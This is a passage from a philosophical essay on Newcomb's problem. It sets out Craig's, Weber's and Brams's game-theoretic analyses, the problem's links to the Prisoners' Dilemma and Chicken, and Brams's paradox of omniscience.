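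Nozick also favoured two boxes, except when the being sees into the future and is no more likely to be wrong than a bystander who watches P choose. In that case, he thought P should take only the opaque box. This is compatible with Lewis's position. Lewis stipulates that P's choice has no effect on the prediction, and adds that making the prediction first is a good but perhaps not infallible way to ensure this. If the being sees the choice itself, the choice may well affect the prediction.

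A perfect record alone does not justify one-boxing. Schmidtz and Wright imagine a predictor who never has a million dollars to give, so he always leaves the opaque box empty. Everyone learns this beforehand and takes both boxes. He has never been wrong, but a person who took one box would get nothing.

Some philosophers, including J. L. Mackie, think that if the being sees the future, the choice must cause the earlier prediction. Craig denies this for God. A proposition such as "P will take one box" is true because of what P does, but this relation is semantic, not causal. God believes all true propositions, so his belief depends on P's choice without being an effect of it. Craig concludes that dominance reasoning fails and that P should take one box.

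This may explain how God's belief depends on the choice, but we also need to explain how the money does. God acts on the belief by putting the million in the box, which is an ordinary past event. If the million would not have been there had P taken both boxes, then P's choice makes a difference to that event. A causal theorist who counts this as influence should say that P should take one box, since P is then choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. A causal theorist who counts only ordinary causation as influence will ask why a semantic relation should matter to a decision.

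Craig has a stronger argument if God *cannot* be wrong than if God merely never is. If God cannot be wrong, there is no possible situation in which P takes both boxes and finds the million, even if we keep as much of the past the same as we can. But Craig then has to make some odd claims about what would happen. Suppose P has resolved to take one box and, before doing so, sees the million inside. Craig says that if P were to take both boxes after all, the million would turn out to have been a hallucination or somehow unreal.

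Brams's definition of omniscience does not specify how SB predicts, so it covers both a being who reads brains and one who sees the future. The difference does not matter to an evidential theorist, who needs to know only that the prediction is accurate. A causal theorist would take both boxes if SB reads brains but might take only one if SB sees the choice itself.

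## What changes when the being is a player with aims of his own?

In the correctness matrix, the being has no aims and makes no choices, and P decides based on the probability that he is right. If the being has aims, P also has to work out what he will do to achieve them. But P's decision depends less on these aims than on whether the being can still change the boxes once he knows what P has chosen.

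### A being who only wants to be right

As an illustration, suppose that the being's only aim is to predict correctly, and that he and P know each other's aims.

| | Being fills the opaque box | Being leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | P gets $1,000,000; being is right | P gets $0; being is wrong |
| Take both boxes | P gets $1,001,000; being is wrong | P gets $1,000; being is right |

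If the being must choose without knowing P's choice, P gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the being does. The being can see this, so he leaves the opaque box empty and P gets $1,000. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only his own.

If the being learns P's choice before he fills the box, he will put in $1,000,000 if P takes only that box and nothing if P takes both. P is then choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, so P takes only the one box.

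The being is right in both games, but P wins a thousand times as much in the second. In the first game the being needs no special power, only the knowledge that P is rational. If P took one box anyway, the being would be wrong and P would get nothing. So P cannot use the being's perfect record to decide what to do unless he also knows how the being achieves it.

Governments can be in P's position in the first game. Weber describes John Broome's example of a government deciding whether to expand the money supply while the public tries to anticipate the decision. The government's best result is an unexpected expansion, which raises employment. Its second best is to do nothing when nobody expects an expansion. An expected expansion only causes inflation, and doing nothing when people expect an expansion causes a recession, the worst result. Expanding is better for the government whatever people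 expect, so the public expects it, and the government ends up with inflation.

### Weber's model

Weber joins the two games in a single model with three steps.

1. The being puts either $1,000,000 or nothing in the opaque box.
2. P takes one box or both, without knowing what the being has done.
3. With some probability *v*, the being sees P's choice and can change the contents. Otherwise they stay as they were.

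The being wants the final contents to match P's choice, and both players know *v*. If he gets to the third step with the power to revise, he will therefore reward a one-boxer and empty the box for a two-boxer. P can expect the following amounts:

| | Being filled the box at first | Being left it empty at first |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 × *v* |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *v*) | $1,000 |

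In both columns, one-boxing is better by $1,000,000 × *v* − $1,000. P should therefore take one box if *v* is at least 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001. At exactly 0.001 the two choices are equally good, and Weber breaks the tie in favour of one box. If *v* is 0.01, one-boxing is $9,000 better. The being can calculate this too, so he fills the box at the start when *v* is above 0.001 and leaves it empty when *v* is below. He is therefore always right and never has to revise anything.

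Brams's threshold of 0.5005 is for how often the being is right, while Weber's threshold of 0.001 is for *v*, the chance that P's choice changes what is in the box. If *v* is 0.0005, the being's accuracy is 100%, far above Brams's threshold, but P should still take both boxes.

The two thresholds coincide in one case, when the being tosses a coin to decide what to put in the box at first. He is right whenever he gets to revise, and half the time when he does not, so his accuracy is *v* + (1 − *v*)/2, or 0.5005 when *v* is 0.001. All of his accuracy above one half comes from reacting to P's choice, so a causal theorist can accept Brams's threshold here, but would not if the accuracy came from studying P's character beforehand.

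Weber offers the model as a resolution of Newcomb's paradox, with P's belief about *v* as the "secret ingredient". But in Nozick's story the being has already filled the boxes before P chooses, so *v* is zero and P should take both. Two-boxers have no reason to object to this. The threshold is 0.001, which is also how much a causal theorist would have to doubt that the boxes are really fixed to justify taking only one.

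Weber also shows how a being could build a very accurate record without knowing anything about the people he plays. If their beliefs about *v* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one person in a thousand takes both boxes. A being who fills the box for everyone at the start is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. But he is wrong about nearly all the two-boxers, who leave with $1,001,000.

If P enjoys risk, the being may have no first move that guarantees a correct prediction. Suppose P values a sum of money in proportion to its square, so that two million is worth four times as much to him as one million. When *v* is between one in a million and about 0.002, P then takes both boxes if he thinks the being has filled the opaque one, and only the opaque box if he thinks it is empty.

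### Does Brams's condition answer Weber?

Weber objects that an accuracy fixed from outside the game conflicts with the game's equilibrium, which assumes that the being is a player. Brams's condition that the being has no control over his correctness therefore partly answers the objection, since without a second player there is no equilibrium. Nozick's graduate student from another planet might have a brain scanner that is right nine times in ten and whose accuracy he cannot improve at will. However, he could ignore the scanner and reason, as the being does in the first game, that P will take both boxes and that he should therefore leave the opaque one empty. If he is willing to do that, the 90 per cent figure no longer applies to his predictions. Brams therefore needs a being who never reasons about P's incentives, which is a stronger condition than having no control over his correctness.

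Weber also takes a number from outside the game, because the model doesn't explain why P believes that *v* is 0.01 rather than 0.0001. But *v* is part of the game's rules, whereas accuracy depends partly on how people play under those rules.

The complaint is more damaging to the analogies Brams draws with the Prisoners' Dilemma, which are Weber's target. Both players in that game have preferences and choose strategies to satisfy them, and the condition about control can't help Brams there.

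### From Newcomb's problem to the Prisoners' Dilemma

P's four possible prizes in Newcomb's problem rank in the same order as a player's outcomes in the Prisoners' Dilemma. In the 1975 article, Brams turns the problem into the dilemma by making it symmetrical, so that the predictor ranks the outcomes from his side as P does from his. P cooperates by taking one box and defects by taking both, while the predictor cooperates by filling the opaque box and defects by leaving it empty. SB's ranking comes first in each cell.

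| | P cooperates | P defects |
|---|---|---|
| SB cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| SB defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Unlike a being who wants to be right, this SB most prefers that P take only the opaque box and find it empty, which in Newcomb's problem would be a wrong prediction. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, accordingly limits the connection with prisoners' dilemmas to versions in which the chooser and the predictor would both prefer a correctly predicted one-box choice to a correctly predicted two-box choice. A being who only wants to be right is indifferent between these two outcomes.

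Defection is better for each player whatever the other does, so without prediction they end up at (2, 2). Now suppose SB predicts P's choice with accuracy *p* and matches it, cooperating if he expects cooperation and defecting if he expects defection. Let P's payoffs be *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, from best to worst. He can expect

- from cooperating: *px* + (1 − *p*)*z*
- from defecting: *py* + (1 − *p*)*w*

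and cooperation pays when *p* is greater than

(*w* − *z*) / ((*w* − *z*) + (*x* − *y*)).

This threshold is 3/4 for the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, and again 0.5005 for the sums of money in Newcomb's problem. The ranks only give an order, so the 3/4 should not be taken too seriously. For example, if P's best outcome were worth 9 instead of 4, SB would have to be right more than eight times in nine.

The formula assumes that SB matches P's choice, but SB has no obvious reason to do so. If he foresees that P will cooperate, he would rather defect and get 4. Brams therefore assumes that both players are predictable, and that one leads and the other follows. He notes that the result agrees with metagame theory, in which players choose rules for responding to each other, not just single acts.

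A follower who can foresee the leader's choice has four possible rules: always cooperate, always defect, match the leader's choice, or do the opposite. If the leader knows which rule he is facing, he does best to cooperate with a follower who matches and to defect against the other three. Matching then gives the follower a payoff of 3, always defecting gives him 2, and the other two rules give him 1. So the follower should match, provided the leader can tell which rule he is using.

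Whether the follower does better by matching depends on how well the leader can tell matching from constant defection. For illustration, suppose that the follower always predicts correctly and that the leader distinguishes the two strategies with probability *g*. A follower who matches can expect 3*g* + 2(1 − *g*), and one who always defects can expect 2*g* + 4(1 − *g*). Matching is better if *g* is greater than 2/3.

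Cooperation therefore depends on P's ability to predict SB, as well as SB's ability to predict P. In *Superior Beings*, Brams admits that it may be unreasonable to assume an ordinary person has this ability. He finds the assumption much more reasonable for the superpowers in the arms race, because both had reconnaissance satellites and other means of detection. But satellites photograph missiles that already exist, so a government that responds to the photographs is reacting to what its rival has done. That is easier than predicting what the rival will do, and it requires a game with more than one round.

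In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, Brams and Kilgour (2017) avoid the difficulty by leaving out the Prisoners' Dilemma and considering only games in which the predictor's best choice depends on what the other player does. The predictor then has his own reason to act on his prediction. In three of these games, the other player has the same ranking of outcomes as in the Prisoners' Dilemma, and the threshold is again 3/4. Newcomb's problem can take this form too. If the being would rather be right than wrong and prefers one-boxers to two-boxers, he will match P's choice of his own accord.

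Brams and Kilgour apply one of the three games to Iran and Israel between 2012 and 2015. They rank the outcomes so that Iran prefers developing nuclear weapons to not developing them, whatever Israel does, while Israel wants to attack only if Iran is developing them. If Israel's intelligence is good enough, Iran does better not to develop weapons, and both countries prefer this result to an Israeli attack on a weapons programme. Brams and Kilgour suggest that this helps explain the 2015 nuclear agreement. The evidence is thin, because they chose the rankings after the event and left out economic sanctions, which they think were a major factor.

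### Lewis and the lesson of the link

David Lewis reached the Prisoners' Dilemma by a different route in 1979. He imagined two prisoners who are each offered $1,000, and who each get $1,000,000 if the other leaves his thousand alone. Neither prisoner predicts anything, but if they think alike, each one's choice is good evidence of the other's, so each serves as the other's predictor. Lewis concluded that the dilemma is "two Newcomb Problems side by side". Woodward's *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* disputes this, and Sobel thinks it is true of some Prisoners' Dilemmas but not all. If the prisoners are strangers with no reason to think alike, for example, neither learns much about the other from his own choice.

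Brams and Lewis agree that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are connected, but they draw opposite conclusions. Brams starts from one-boxing and arrives at cooperation, while Lewis two-boxes and so defects in the dilemma, however alike the prisoners are. The connection makes it hard to defend one-boxing and defecting, or two-boxing and cooperating, when the prisoners are nearly certain to choose alike, but it doesn't favour either Brams's position or Lewis's.

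Leslie (1991) thought Lewis should have been persuaded by his own comparison. Leslie imagines having an exact double in another half of the universe, who must do whatever he does. To kill a bird over there, he only has to throw a stone over here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and grants that it is not true causation, but considers it just as good for getting things done. A causal theorist will reply that Leslie's stone never touches the other bird. The two sides disagree, as Horgan and Lewis did, about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

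Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, accepts Lewis's connection between Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma and uses it to explain why both answers seem right. Two-boxing is correct if the game is played once, and one-boxing if it is repeated an indefinite number of times. Nozick's description could fit either game. In both, the players' positions are symmetrical, so they will behave alike, and the predictor needs no supernatural ability to succeed.

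Very little repetition is needed to justify taking one box. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* of another, and that the being fills the box until P first takes both, then leaves it empty for good. If P always takes one box, he can expect 1,000,000/(1 − *d*) dollars. If he takes both from the start, he can expect 1,001,000 + 1,000*d*/(1 − *d*). One-boxing is at least as good when *d* is 0.001 or more, the same figure as in Weber's model. But the players must not know which round is the last. Weber cites Roy Sorensen's observation that two-boxing still results if the number of rounds is finite, because P has nothing to lose by taking both in the final round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn.

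This explains well why people who imagine a long relationship with the being take one box. It fits Nozick's story less well, because there the being has played many times but with many different people, and P has no later rounds in which the being could punish him.

### Chicken and the paradox of omniscience

In the games so far, P has done at least as well against an accurate predictor as he would have without one. Chicken is the first game in which predicting accurately hurts the predictor. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. SB's ranking is again listed first.

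| | P swerves | P keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| SB swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| SB keeps going | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If SB foresees that P will swerve, he keeps going. If he foresees that P will keep going, he swerves, since his second-worst outcome is better than a crash. P knows this, so he is choosing between his own second-worst outcome (2) and his best (4), and he keeps going. Because SB foresees this, he has to give way, and P gains the same advantage as if he had ripped off his steering wheel in full view of SB.

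Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience and finds it in six of the 78 games with two strategies for each player. In two other games, P can hold SB to an outcome that SB ranks lower than P does, but that outcome is only P's second best. Both players would prefer another outcome in those two games, but SB's omniscience prevents them from reaching it. Brams discusses the paradox and Newcomb's problem in the same chapter of *Divine Games*.

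The paradox requires P to know about SB's power. If SB could keep it secret, he would wait for an opponent who was going to swerve, then keep going and win. SB is also safer if he makes mistakes. With the ranks as payoffs and *p* as SB's accuracy, P can expect 1 + 3*p* from keeping going and 3 − *p* from swerving, so he should keep going whenever *p* is above one half. If a crash is worth −100 to P instead of 1, he should keep going only if SB is right more than 98 per cent of the time, so SB's errors protect him more when a crash is worse for P.

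Brams avoids the paradox by changing the rules so that the players can move and countermove from the outcome they first reach. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox has no resolution in "normal games", and that other divine attributes besides omniscience can be a disadvantage in them. If a normal game is one in which each player chooses once, the two positions are compatible, because SB can escape the paradox only when the rules allow further moves.

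### Who gains from prediction

The table compares four games with and without an accurate predictor whose ability P knows about. Pairs of ranks list SB first.

| Game | Without prediction | With prediction | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revelation game | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | Neither |
| Newcomb's problem, being sees the choice and wants to be right | P gets $1,000 | P gets $1,000,000 | P |
| Prisoners' Dilemma, SB matches P's choice | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | Both |
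| Chicken | No single equilibrium | 2, 4 | P |

P never loses in these games. If SB makes his best reply to what he foresees, the same is true of any game with a Nash equilibrium in which each player makes a definite choice. P can choose his part of the equilibrium, and SB will foresee this and reply with his own part, so P gets at least his equilibrium payoff. Sometimes P can do better.

P can lose only if there is no such equilibrium, which happens when he needs to be unpredictable. Suppose that P and SB each secretly place a coin heads or tails up, and SB wins if the coins match. Foresight lets SB win every time instead of about half the time. In Newcomb's problem, P has no reason to hide his choice if he means to take one box, because he gets the million only if SB foresees it.
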